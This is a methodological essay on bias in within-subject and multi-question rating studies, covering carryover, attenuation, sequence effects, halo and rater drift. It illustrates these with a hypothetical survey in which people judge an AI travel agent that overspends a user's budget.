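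Liu and Zhang simulated studies of increasing size with a fixed gap taken from one of Jordan and colleagues' experiments. Coverage fell to about 37%, then recovered only because the test began to reject almost every time, which returned the researcher to using first answers. If the researcher always pools, the interval narrows around τ + δ/2 as the sample grows, and its coverage of τ falls towards zero.

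### How large a gap would overturn the result?

Liu and Zhang suggest that researchers argue from the content of the study that the gap should be small, then report how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. If the gap is δ, the corrected estimate is the pooled estimate minus δ/2. The result stops being significant at the 5% level once that corrected figure drops to 1.96 standard errors. Solving for δ, and expressing it as a multiple of the pooled estimate, gives

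2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|)

where t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. For t = 6, the answer is 1.35. The carryover gap would have to be 1.35 times as large as the estimated effect, and point in the same direction, before the effect lost its significance.

The travel-agent study with 196 raters is more fragile. Its pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.107, so an estimate of 0.30 gives a t of 2.8. The threshold is then 0.6 times the estimate, which means a gap of 0.18 points would be enough to make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

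Liu and Zhang looked at 33 published papers with within-subject designs to see whether gaps of that size occur. Most lacked two opposite orders or usable data, but six had both, along with a significant pooled result. Across these six and two methodological studies, the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled effect in absolute value, while the gap needed to overturn significance averaged 1.17 times the pooled effect.

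The direction of the gaps is also reassuring. In five of the eight papers the average gap was negative, meaning that pooling had understated the effect, and correcting for a negative gap can't make a real effect vanish. Among the other three, the largest average was 0.24. These estimates are noisy and none of the papers is about AI outputs, so they are only a rough guide for the travel agent. If a result survives the analysis, its direction is secure, but the size of the effect may still be wrong.

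### How much bias have surveys found?

In six experiments, Clifford and colleagues found no significant difference between effects estimated from single answers and those estimated from repeated answers. They concluded that worries about bias were mostly unfounded, and many researchers adopted repeated measurement because of this finding. But six experiments of ordinary size could easily miss a moderate bias.

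Jordan and colleagues ran a much larger check. Each of their 13,163 participants took part in all six experiments. They answered once in two experiments, chosen at random, and twice in the other four. Repeated answers gave a smaller effect than single answers in 16 of the 18 comparisons across the three samples.

In a February 2025 draft, the effect was 20.0% smaller on average, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. The version published in 2026, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, also reports consistent shrinkage (attenuation), and Liu and Zhang put the average at roughly 20%.

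The results of the within-subject experiments alone are less clear. Each experiment compared two wordings of one question, and the table shows how the effect changed when people answered both.

| Wordings compared | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | −21.3% | −33.1% | −20.0% |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | −17.3% | −43.2% | −15.0% |
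| A methadone clinic two miles away or a quarter of a mile away | −10.8% | +76.5% | +7.6% |

The average for these nine results is a reduction of 14.9%, which isn't statistically significant. Without the clinic result from Prolific, it is 22.7% and significant. The other two samples didn't show a similar jump, as they should have if seeing both distances made the difference more striking. Within-subject attenuation is probably about as large here as in the other experiments, but this is less certain because dropping an inconvenient result after seeing it is bad practice.

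The other three experiments used the pre-post design. Liu and Zhang suggest that carryover is plausibly equal across conditions there, because everyone has already answered the same question. Yet the effect was 21.0% smaller in these experiments, a statistically significant difference. One explanation is *consistency pressure*, a person's tendency to keep later answers in line with earlier ones. It reduces the change in people whom the new information would have moved, but has little effect on people whose answers would have stayed much the same anyway. Carryover can therefore be unequal even when everyone answers the same first question.

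If consistency pressure is at work, it should mainly affect people who remember what they said. Jordan and colleagues found some support for this. After the second answer in the pre-post experiments, they asked people whether their view had changed. Among those who reported this correctly, the effect was 54% smaller than when people answered only once, compared with 2% smaller among those who got it wrong.

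The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. Anyone whose answer stayed the same could be right simply by saying "no change", so the group that answered correctly contains too few people whose answers the information had changed. The information's effect would therefore look smaller in that group even without any pressure to be consistent.

People often forget their earlier answers. Half of those whose answers had changed said their view had stayed the same, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction.

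If memory causes the attenuation, putting more questions between the two answers should reduce it. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the number of short survey items in between, from zero to about twenty, and found the opposite. Each extra item shrank the effect by about 1.4% of its average size. They call this negligible, although over ten items it would add up to 14%. Some of the intervening items were repeated questions from other experiments, and practice with those could have caused the trend. A researcher has no reason to add filler to a travel-agent survey to keep the two versions apart.

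### When a biased estimate is closer to the truth

A reduction of 20% would turn the travel agent's 0.30-point effect into 0.24, a bias of 0.06 points. The pooled estimate is more precise, and its bias can be weighed against that precision using the *mean squared error*, which is the squared bias plus the variance. With N raters, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared error is 9/N for the first-answer estimate and 0.0036 + 2.25/N for the pooled one. The two are equal at 1,875 raters, and with fewer raters the pooled estimate tends to be closer to the true effect.

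The table gives the root mean squared error, which is a typical error in points on the seven-point scale, and the coverage of the pooled estimate's 95% interval.

| Raters | Typical error, first answers only | Typical error, pooled | Coverage of the pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.214 | 0.123 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 76% |
| 1,875 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 0.042 | 0.064 | 19% |

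With 1,000 raters, the pooled estimate is still the better guess, but its interval misses the true effect about a quarter of the time. A researcher who reports the pooled estimate should say that it probably understates the effect.

Attenuation also reduces power. If the expected observed effect is 0.24 instead of 0.30, a within-subject study needs about 307 raters instead of 196, which is still far fewer than the 785 needed for a between-subject study.

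The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the effect, because the bias is a percentage of it. If disclosure raised acceptability by 1.5 points, a 20% reduction would be 0.30 points, and first answers would give the better estimate with 75 or more raters. So the case for pooling is strongest for small effects, which are also hard to detect in between-subject studies.

All this treats the first answer as the correct one, which makes sense if the researcher wants to know how people react to one agent with nothing to compare it with.

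### Overt, epochal and stealth designs

List identifies three assumptions that a within-subject study requires beyond those of a between-subject study. A *balanced panel* means that everyone stays until the end and the researcher has all their answers. *Temporal stability* means that the same condition would get the same answer at either time. *Causal transience* means that the effect of one condition has worn off before the next begins.

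This last assumption is stricter than a zero carryover gap, which allows lasting effects as long as they are equal on average. List needs the stricter version to learn how the effect varies between individuals. If carryover differs from rater to rater, it can cancel in the average and still distort every rater's difference.

List then sorts within-subject designs by which assumption is doubtful. In an *overt* design, such as showing a rater the two travel-agent versions on consecutive pages, causal transience is hard to believe. In an *epochal* design, temporal stability is doubtful. For example, a researcher might collect ratings of the undisclosed version in March and of the disclosed version in September, and a scandal about AI agents in between could have changed what everyone thinks of them.

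In a *stealth* design, both assumptions are more believable, and List thinks researchers should choose within-subject without hesitation. The nearest equivalent for the travel agent is the single-decision study with many different stories, each shown in only one version. Raters never see the same trip twice, so they have no earlier answer to match, though they still judge many stories one after another.

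### Long runs of items

Raters who score forty stories have to work out what a 3 or a 6 means as they go. Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this process in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, using a task that leaves little room for differences in taste. Workers on Prolific saw circles of different sizes one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest. They earned a bonus for accuracy and couldn't change earlier answers.

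In the first experiment, 240 workers each judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Workers scored the first circle closer to the middle of the scale, whatever its size, and spread their scores out as they saw more of the set. The smallest circles therefore got their highest scores when they came first, and the largest when they came last, though the difference was smaller for the largest.

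The second experiment tested whether earlier items set the standard for later ones. Fifty workers each judged ten circles. Half saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and the other half saw the same five large circles twice. The last five circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 in the first group and 6.78 in the second.

That difference is very large, but it is weak evidence of how large the shift would be for AI outputs. Workers had instructions to judge each circle relative to the set, so those who had seen only large circles were right to rate them lower. A question about acceptability doesn't require a ranking, and raters already have some idea of what behaviour is acceptable.

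The third experiment shows that the order in which items are presented can reverse how two of them compare. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Afterwards, half of them correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the two circles scores that didn't match that order. A second group of fifty saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, and 47 of them both remembered which of the two was bigger and scored them in the correct order.

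Wang and Pananjady explain this with a simple formula. If the item in position *t* ranks *r*-th from the bottom among the items so far, its score as a fraction of the scale is

r/(t + 1)

The first circle gets 1/2 whatever its size, because there is nothing to compare it with. The last circle in the reversed comparison is second from the bottom of five, so it gets 2/6, even though it is bigger. This rule provably minimises the expected squared error for someone who starts with no idea of the range. A rater can therefore produce sequence effects by doing the job as well as possible, so telling people to concentrate won't remove them.

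If raters keep to the middle of the scale until they have seen more, their first answers will understate the difference they would report later, which complicates using those answers as a standard of truth. Researchers should be able to reduce this problem by having raters first score a few practice stories that cover the range, then discarding those scores. Wang and Pananjady mention a related method in which organisers of large essay-marking programmes occasionally insert calibration essays and give markers feedback when they deviate.

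The previous item can also affect a score. With *contrast*, an item looks better after a bad one and worse after a good one. With *assimilation*, its score moves towards the previous item's. Wang and Pananjady report that researchers have found both effects in sports judging, and a negative correlation between successive decisions by courts and loan reviewers. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) described a contrast effect in their own ratings. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

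Random order removes much of this problem. Suppose any story scores 0.20 points lower when it follows a disclosed one. If the versions alternate, every undisclosed story after the first loses those points, while no disclosed story does, and the estimated effect rises from 0.30 to about 0.50. If the researcher shuffles ten disclosed and ten undisclosed stories, the drop affects both versions almost equally, and the bias shrinks to about 0.01.

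Fatigue needs a separate check. If tired raters mark everything half a point lower, random order cancels that drop too. But if they stop reading closely and miss the sentence in which the agent admits overspending, the effect shrinks in later stories, and random order can't restore it. Researchers can check for this by estimating the effect separately for early and late stories. Liu and Zhang describe a similar check for conjoint experiments, in which researchers compare an attribute's effect across a series of choices between profiles.

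### Measuring drift with hidden repeats

A rater's standard can also move gradually over hours or weeks. To detect such *drift*, researchers can show some early items again later, without telling the rater, and compare the two answers.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing the phrase, without knowing whether each came from 2019 or 2026, and labelled each use annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, each annotator saw 40 early sentences again later, mixed in with the rest under new identifiers.

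One annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Both found most uses legitimate, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. The two annotators agreed with each other on 74% of sentences.

Drift and ordinary indecision both lower the share of identical answers, so the direction of the changes matters as well. If a rater changes eight labels out of forty, four each way, the cause is probably indecision. If seven of the eight go from "legitimate" to "annoying", the standard has probably moved. On the travel-agent scale, the average change from the first score to the second estimates drift. If those changes have a standard deviation of 1.2, forty repeats give a standard error of 0.19, so a drift of less than about 0.4 points in one rater would be hard to tell from noise. Five repeats from each of fifty raters would reduce the standard error of their average drift to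 about 0.08.

Zamaraeva and colleagues saw some signs that one annotator became more sensitive to the phrase. That annotator marked only four uses from 2019 as annoying, all in the second batch, but the annotator's rate stayed flat throughout the labelling. The researchers argue that drift is less of a threat to comparisons than to absolute rates, because random order spreads it across old and new papers. Similarly, if participants in a travel-agent study came to judge agents more harshly in general, the difference between disclosed and undisclosed stories would still hold, but a figure such as "62% of silent overspending is unacceptable" might not.

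The argument fails if the mix of items changes between sessions, and the second batch in this study contained a larger share of recent papers. The researchers also compared old and new papers within each batch, which avoids the problem. They kept some 2019 sentences in the second batch because the share of items that deserve a label can change how readily annotators apply it. Similarly, a set of forty stories in which nearly every agent misbehaves could make raters more lenient towards each one.

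Repeated items can measure drift only if raters don't recall and copy their earlier answers. Gailit and colleagues had two annotators score 250 texts for subjectivity, from 0 to 100, and score them again four months later. Both recognised some of the texts, but neither remembered the scores they had given. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. It would probably be higher for typical texts, since the researchers had chosen 220 of the 250 because the original annotators disagreed sharply about them. To measure drift fairly, the repeated items should be a random sample.

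## Do linked questions about one item change the answers?

Carryover can also occur between several questions about the same item. In most of the experiments below, earlier questions changed later answers, typically by a few percentage points or a few tenths of a scale point. In some, the averages barely changed but each rater's answers became more consistent with each other. This can be a bigger problem than a shift in the averages, because researchers usually ask linked questions to learn how a rater's judgements relate to each other.

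No published experiment seems to directly compare linked sequences with single decisions for judgements of AI behaviour. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closest, with ratings of AI-written text. The remaining evidence comes from people who labelled tweets, scored essays and profiles, judged art or reviewed restaurants. It is a reasonable guide to what can go wrong in the travel-agent study, but a poor guide to how large the effects would be.

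### How one question can affect the next

The questions in the travel-agent sequence are "Was this acceptable?", "Should the agent have asked first?" and "Would your answer change if the user had been told?" One of these questions could affect the answer to another in at least four ways.

An earlier question can make a consideration *salient*, meaning the rater thinks about something they would otherwise have overlooked. A rater who reads about a $920 trip on an $800 budget may think mostly about the extra $120. If the researcher starts with "Should the agent have asked first?", the rater also thinks about permission and may give the agent a lower acceptability score, even though the rater's values haven't changed.

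A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's overall impression of an item influences their scores for specific qualities. Someone annoyed about the money may also rate the agent as careless, dishonest and hard to understand, even though its itinerary was clear. The impression comes from the item, so the effect can occur whichever question comes first.

Raters feel pressure to answer consistently across questions about one item, much as they do across two versions of an item. A rater who has just scored the agent 6 for acceptability may hesitate to say that it should have asked first, because the two answers seem contradictory even though they are compatible.

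Finally, raters may infer that a second question is meant to get a different answer, because people generally assume that a questioner has a reason for asking. "Would your answer change if the user had been told?" is an odd question if the answer is no, so some raters will say yes even if disclosure makes no difference to them. Raters may also guess the hypothesis of the whole study, which is a broader problem of the same kind.

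Halo effects and consistency pressure make answers more alike. Answers become less alike when raters infer that they should answer a new question differently, and salience can have either effect. If a study finds no overall change, opposing effects could have cancelled out.

### One screen or two

The most detailed evidence on question order comes from content moderation. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Beck, Eckman and colleagues published in 2022. Raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, raters found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. With the questions on separate screens and hate speech first, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%. With offensive language first, they were 39.3% and 33.8%. Reversing the order changed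 the hate-speech rate by 7.3 percentage points, but the offensive-language rate by only 1.6.

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which they randomly assigned 917 people on Prolific to five formats. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and every tweet got three labels in each format.

| How raters answered | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
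| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

When the two questions about a tweet appeared on consecutive screens, their order mattered much less than in the earlier experiment. Raters found hate speech 1.4 percentage points more often when the hate speech question came first. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it is only about twice what the standard error would be if all of the roughly 18,000 labels were independent. Each rater gave up to 50 labels, so the labels are not independent and the evidence for the difference is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

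The single screen made more difference. Raters who saw both categories together found offensive language about 7 points less often than raters who saw them on consecutive screens. This may be partly because the single screen let raters tick whatever applied, while the separate screens made them answer each question. A rater in a hurry could tick the first box, which was hate speech, and move on. Kern and colleagues also suggest that seeing the categories together led raters to exaggerate the difference between them, which would fit the idea that raters expect two questions to have different answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers say they should have included a sixth format with the boxes reversed.

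Two groups in the table answered the hate-speech question before the offensive-language question. One group answered it for all its tweets before moving on to offensive language, and found hate speech in 33.5% of them. The other group answered both questions about each tweet before seeing the next, and found hate speech in 29.6%. A likely reason for the difference is that after the first tweet, raters in the second group knew a question about offensive language was coming, so they could save "hate speech" for the worst tweets and label the merely crude ones offensive.

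The same would happen to a rater who judged forty travel-agent stories with the same three questions. By the second story they would know all three, so the other two could influence their answer to "Was this acceptable?" even if it always came first. Only their first answer about the first story would be free of this influence.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed these labels to measure how much uncertainty the choice of format adds. Across the five formats, the rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language. A standard error based only on the number of tweets would be less than 1 point, so a researcher who uses one format and reports that standard error may be leaving out the larger source of uncertainty. AI models that labelled the same tweets varied even more across task designs.

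### Checking for errors before scoring quality

Hosking and colleagues had people judge 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest taken from the original datasets. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and contradictions, and then gave it an overall quality score from 1 to 5. A different group gave only the quality score. Nobody could take part in both groups.

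Here are the average quality scores.

| Source of the text | Quality question only | Quality after checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The error questions lowered the average by only about 0.06 points. The reference texts also fell from third place to last in the ranking, but the gaps are so small that this could easily be chance.

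The correlation between errors and overall quality changed more consistently. It was stronger for almost every kind of error when the quality scores came from people who had also checked for errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors makes raters give those errors more weight.

That is probably right, but this comparison exaggerates the effect. Suppose a rater thinks a correct date is wrong. They will mark a factual error and lower the quality score, so their two answers will agree. Someone in the other group who knows the date will give a high score, which won't match the first rater's error mark. The correlation would therefore be stronger within the group that answered both questions even if the error questions had no effect on the quality scores. A fairer test would correlate error marks from a third group with the quality scores from each of the other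 two.

Survey research also supports the conclusion. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Garbarski and colleagues, who found that specific questions correlate more strongly with an overall evaluation when they come before it. Everyone answers both kinds of question, whichever comes first, so mistakes that affect both of a rater's answers can't explain the stronger correlation. In the travel-agent study, asking about permission first would probably make permission look more important to acceptability than it is for people who haven't been asked about it.

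Specific questions don't always change the overall judgement. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) covers 25 scenarios in which participants made a moral judgement either before or after answering questions about the details of the case. The researchers tested each scenario for a difference between the two orders and found none. They suggest that people had already considered those details when making their judgement. This is plausible for a short story about an obvious dilemma, where the questions bring up nothing new. But 25 separate tests could all miss a small, consistent shift that one combined test would detect.

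### When one impression colours every score

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, compared single and linked questions more directly, although on texts written by people. Crowd workers in Japan scored 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one version of the task, a worker scored a text on one criterion, and in the other on all five at once. Each text received 74 to 100 scores per criterion in each version.

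The average scores were almost identical in the two versions, and for the restaurant reviews both averages were 3.64. But the five scores a worker gave to the same text were closer together when the worker gave them all at once. Their variance fell by 37% for reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and by 28% for profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404). Ito and Kashima attribute these drops to a halo effect.

Some of the drop probably has other causes. The researchers ran the single-criterion tasks on different days, so a worker might have been in a stricter mood when scoring a review's coherence on Monday than when scoring its readability on Tuesday. Such mood differences make the scores differ more, and they disappear when the worker gives all five scores in one sitting. Workers who scored five criteria at once also used 3 and 4 more often, and their scores on any one criterion varied less from text to text.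 Haste would explain this narrower spread, but a halo effect wouldn't. The five-criterion task paid five cents, or one cent per score, while the single-criterion task paid two cents.

The researchers also tried to remove the halo afterwards, using a statistical model in which each worker's impression of a text affects all the scores they give it. They treated the average of the 100 single-criterion scores as the truth. With five workers per review, the correlation between estimated and true quality rose from 0.34 to 0.42. The benefit was less consistent for profiles, and the simpler model did better with six workers per profile.

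A longer questionnaire gives halo more chances to affect the ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) asked crowd workers to read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to rate each conversation on 18 qualities, including accuracy, trust, rapport and humanness. Workers rated ten conversations each in a median of 23 minutes, which is less than eight seconds per rating, including reading time.

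Ratings of many of the 18 qualities were nearly interchangeable. Those for satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase were the most closely correlated, and Müller and colleagues conclude that a strong halo effect had collapsed many of the ratings into a single signal of quality. But nobody in this study rated only one quality, so there is nothing to compare the correlations with. Someone who understands what a viewer wants will usually recommend better films and deserve more trust, so these ratings should correlate even if raters judge each quality carefully.

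Research on essay marking faces the same difficulty. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that trained human raters gave for different traits of an essay. The researchers warn that these correlations mostly reflect real ability, because people who organise an essay well tend to write good sentences too. To isolate halo, they used a statistical model to remove general differences and measured the correlation that remained. For the same human raters, the remaining correlation was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the researchers fitted the model to human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when they fitted it to human and AI scores together. Because the result depends so heavily on which scores the model is fitted to, it can't be used to determine how much halo there is.

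Items with a known right answer give more convincing evidence. Hosking and colleagues used *distractors*, responses a model had written for a different prompt. A distractor is irrelevant to the prompt the rater sees, but it should be no less accurate or self-consistent than the model's other responses. Raters correctly marked distractors down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although their instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. In a travel-agent study, the equivalent would be an agent that overspends badly and then explains exactly what it did. If raters score its explanation as unclear, their annoyance about the overspending has affected their clarity ratings.

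Asking only one question wouldn't prevent this, because the impression can come from the item itself. Hosking and colleagues also told models to answer in either a confident or a hesitant tone. Crowd workers found factual errors in 7.1% of the hesitant responses and 2.2% of the confident ones. The researchers carefully checked a subset and found errors in 12.5% of its hesitant responses and 24.6% of its confident ones. Raters might likewise overlook a travel agent's overspending if the agent reports it confidently.

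### Explaining or reflecting first

Linked sequences often ask for a reason as well as a score. Wang and colleagues found that people rated meals out more extremely when they gave the score first. In their first experiment, 219 people recalled either a satisfying or a dissatisfying meal, scored it from 1 to 5, and wrote a review of at least 30 words. Satisfying meals averaged 4.86 when people scored first and 4.21 when they wrote first. Dissatisfying meals averaged 1.87 when people scored first and 2.24 when they wrote first. A second experiment with 232 people showed the same pattern.

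The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.92 for the scores that averaged 4.86, but the highest possible value on a scale that stops at 5 is about 0.75, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Wang and colleagues also compare 7.7 million reviews from Yelp, where users score first, and Letterboxd, where they write first. Yelp's scores are more polarised, but its users mostly review businesses and Letterboxd's review films, so the comparison adds little evidence about the effect of order.

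An experiment on hate speech suggests that reflection can make people's judgements less moderate. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Before rating, 60 of them read a short story about a public dispute, answered an AI interviewer's questions about their own experience, and received a first-person summary of their answers, which they could consult while they worked. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

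Harm ratings averaged 3.12 among people who had reflected on their experience and 2.78 among those who hadn't. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings was 17.3% with reflection and 9.5% without. The two groups had different mixes of topics, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because 25 of the 30 posts got higher ratings after reflection.

The interview may have made relevant experiences more salient, and it may also have revealed what the researchers hoped for. Munir and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that pushing everyone towards one reading would have raised agreement between raters, which instead fell. But raters who went along with the researchers to different degrees would also have disagreed more. The experiment also can't show which part of the procedure mattered, because the story, interview and summary always came together.

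The two studies suggest that the effect of reflection depends on what people reflect about. People who go over the details of a meal remember the slow service at a good one or the decent dessert at a bad one, so their scores move towards the middle. People who have just described their own experience of prejudice see more harm in an ambiguous post. In the travel-agent study, "Explain your score" and "Describe a time when someone spent your money without asking" would both ask people to reflect, but would probably have quite different effects.

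### What coherent answers prove

Asking the same raters linked questions shows how often two judgements occur together, which asking separate groups can't. Suppose one group answers only "Was this acceptable?", and 40% say no. Another group answers only "Should the agent have asked first?", and 70% say yes. The share of people who find the behaviour unacceptable and think the agent should have asked could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. If the same raters answer both questions, the researcher can count them. The share might be 38%, which would mean that nearly everyone who objects to the behaviour also wants the agent to ask. Another 32% would find the behaviour acceptable but still prefer to be asked, which would be useful to a developer deciding when an agent should interrupt its user.

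Asking the same raters a sequence of questions can also show who changes their mind. The researcher can ask about acceptability, then permission, then acceptability again. If the average acceptability rating falls from 3.1 to 2.9, the researcher can see whether most raters moved slightly or a few moved a lot, which separate groups couldn't show. But some answers change for no particular reason, as the hidden repeats in the study of "rather than" showed. The travel-agent study would therefore need a comparison group that answered the acceptability question twice with an unrelated question in between.

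The trouble is that the sequence can manufacture some of the coherence it records. Suppose the researcher asks how acceptable the agent's behaviour was and how honest the agent was, both from 1 to 7. Among people who answer the two questions independently, the scores have the same spread and a correlation of *r*. Now suppose that consistency pressure moves every second answer part of the way, *w*, towards the first:

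second answer = (1 − w) × independent answer + w × first answer

The correlation that the researcher observes is then

[w + (1 − w)r] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r]

Suppose the true correlation between acceptability and honesty ratings is 0.30, and raters move their second answer a quarter of the way toward their first. The observed correlation would be 0.55, but if the two questions have the same average, the averages wouldn't change. A researcher who checked only the averages would find nothing wrong and would report that people closely link acceptability and honesty.

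Studies of AI art show how hard it is to rule out that answering one question about an item affects the answer to another. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, and could then name a favourite. People who chose a picture as their favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge it human-made, after allowing for differences between pictures and between people. A reanalysis of another experiment, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, found a similar pattern. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a "human" guess.

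People may enjoy a work more if they believe a person made it, or they may treat their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. They may also notice something in the work, such as a sense of intention, that affects both judgements. Chen and colleagues discuss all three explanations and add that people may simply give a second answer compatible with the first.

They also review earlier studies, some of which asked for the rating first and others for the guess first. Only one of the closest studies, by Chamberlain and colleagues, randomised the order. In it, 65 people rated the attractiveness of 60 images and sorted them into computer-generated and man-made. They gave lower ratings to images they thought were computer-generated, and the order of the two tasks made no difference.

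That result doesn't rule out consistency pressure. As Chen and colleagues point out, people who want to be consistent will match their second answer to their first whichever question comes first. The link between liking and believed authorship would then appear in both orders. With 65 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

Coherent answers therefore show little on their own. Raters might give them because they have a considered view of AI agents from which all their answers follow, or because they have one vague feeling about the agent and report it three times. Incoherent answers are ambiguous too. A rater who accepts the overspending but wants the agent to ask first may have thought about it more carefully than one whose answers are all favourable or all unfavourable.

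### How to tell real links from manufactured ones

Researchers can use three checks, each of which catches problems that another can miss.

Randomizing the question order shows whether an earlier question shifts the average answer to a later one. Half the raters answer the acceptability question first and half answer the permission question first, and the researcher compares the two halves' acceptability scores. This is a between-subject comparison, so detecting a shift of 0.30 points takes the same 785 raters as the between-subject study of disclosure. The order should vary between raters but stay the same across stories for each rater, because raters who have seen both questions once will expect them again. The order can't be randomized for a question like "Would your answer change if the user had been told?", which makes sense only after the rater has given an answer.

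To learn whether the other questions in a sequence affect answers to a later one, the researcher can add a group that answers only the later question. If answers to the honesty question average 4.0 when it is asked alone and 3.6 when it follows the acceptability question, the earlier question has probably lowered the score. The researcher can also compare the spread of the two groups' answers. In the example above, consistency pressure would reduce the standard deviation of the second answers by about 14% even if it left their average unchanged.

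Researchers can also use separate groups to test whether two judgements are linked, provided the study has many stories. One group scores acceptability, another scores honesty, and the researchers correlate the two groups' average scores across stories. Because no rater answers both questions, raters can't adjust one answer to match the other. If the correlation is still strong, people tend to find the agent unacceptable in the same stories in which they find it dishonest. This design can't show whether individuals who care more about honesty judge acceptability more harshly. It also can't remove a halo effect that influences all raters, such as one from a confident tone.

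A delay between the questions gives raters time to forget their first answer. Two groups in Kern and colleagues' experiment had a short delay because they answered one question for all their tweets before starting the next. Raters found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. The researchers suspect that raters were tired by the second pass and gave worse answers, which would be a drawback of this kind of delay. A few minutes may also be too short, since filler questions didn't reduce the attenuation in Jordan and colleagues' surveys.

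Waiting a week should work better, but it costs more and some raters won't come back. It also weakens real links, because people's answers vary from week to week. To allow for this, the researcher can ask some raters the same question twice, a week apart. Suppose acceptability and honesty scores correlate at 0.35 when a week separates them, and each question correlates with itself at 0.70 over the same period. The correlation between the underlying views is then about

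0.35 / √(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.50

Without this correction, the researcher would attribute the whole drop to consistency pressure, even though part of it was ordinary noise. About 170 raters in each group give 80% power to detect a difference between correlations of 0.55 and 0.30, so this check needs fewer people than the test of question order.

The table shows what each check should reveal under different explanations of the raters' answers.

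| Explanation | Reverse the order | Ask only the later question | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The views really are linked | Same averages, same link | Same average and spread | Link remains after correction for noise |
| An earlier question made something salient | Averages shift | Different average | Shift probably fades |
| One impression colours every score | Link appears in both orders | Often the same average | Link may return when raters reread the story |
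| Raters keep their answers consistent | Link appears in both orders | More spread than in the sequence | Link weakens |
| Raters think a new question wants a new answer | The later answer moves away from the earlier one | Answers closer to those for the other question | Contrast probably fades |

The halo effect is the hardest to distinguish from a real link, because reversing the order of the questions changes neither, and a rater who rereads the story may form the same impression again. Stories with known answers are more useful for this, such as the one in which the agent overspends badly but explains itself perfectly.

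## Is an AI output judged differently alone and beside another?

People often judge an item differently when they see it beside another, sometimes enough to reverse which one they prefer. The clearest demonstrations involve dictionaries and job candidates. The evidence on AI outputs is much weaker. People's ratings and choices often disagree, but two people who use the same format seem to disagree about as often, and the main studies of AI behaviour changed other things along with the format.

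### The torn dictionary

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and gave a price for each, while others saw only one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, with a difference about seven times its standard error. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the dictionary that looked new. Chance would produce a difference as large as this second one about one time in ten, but the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

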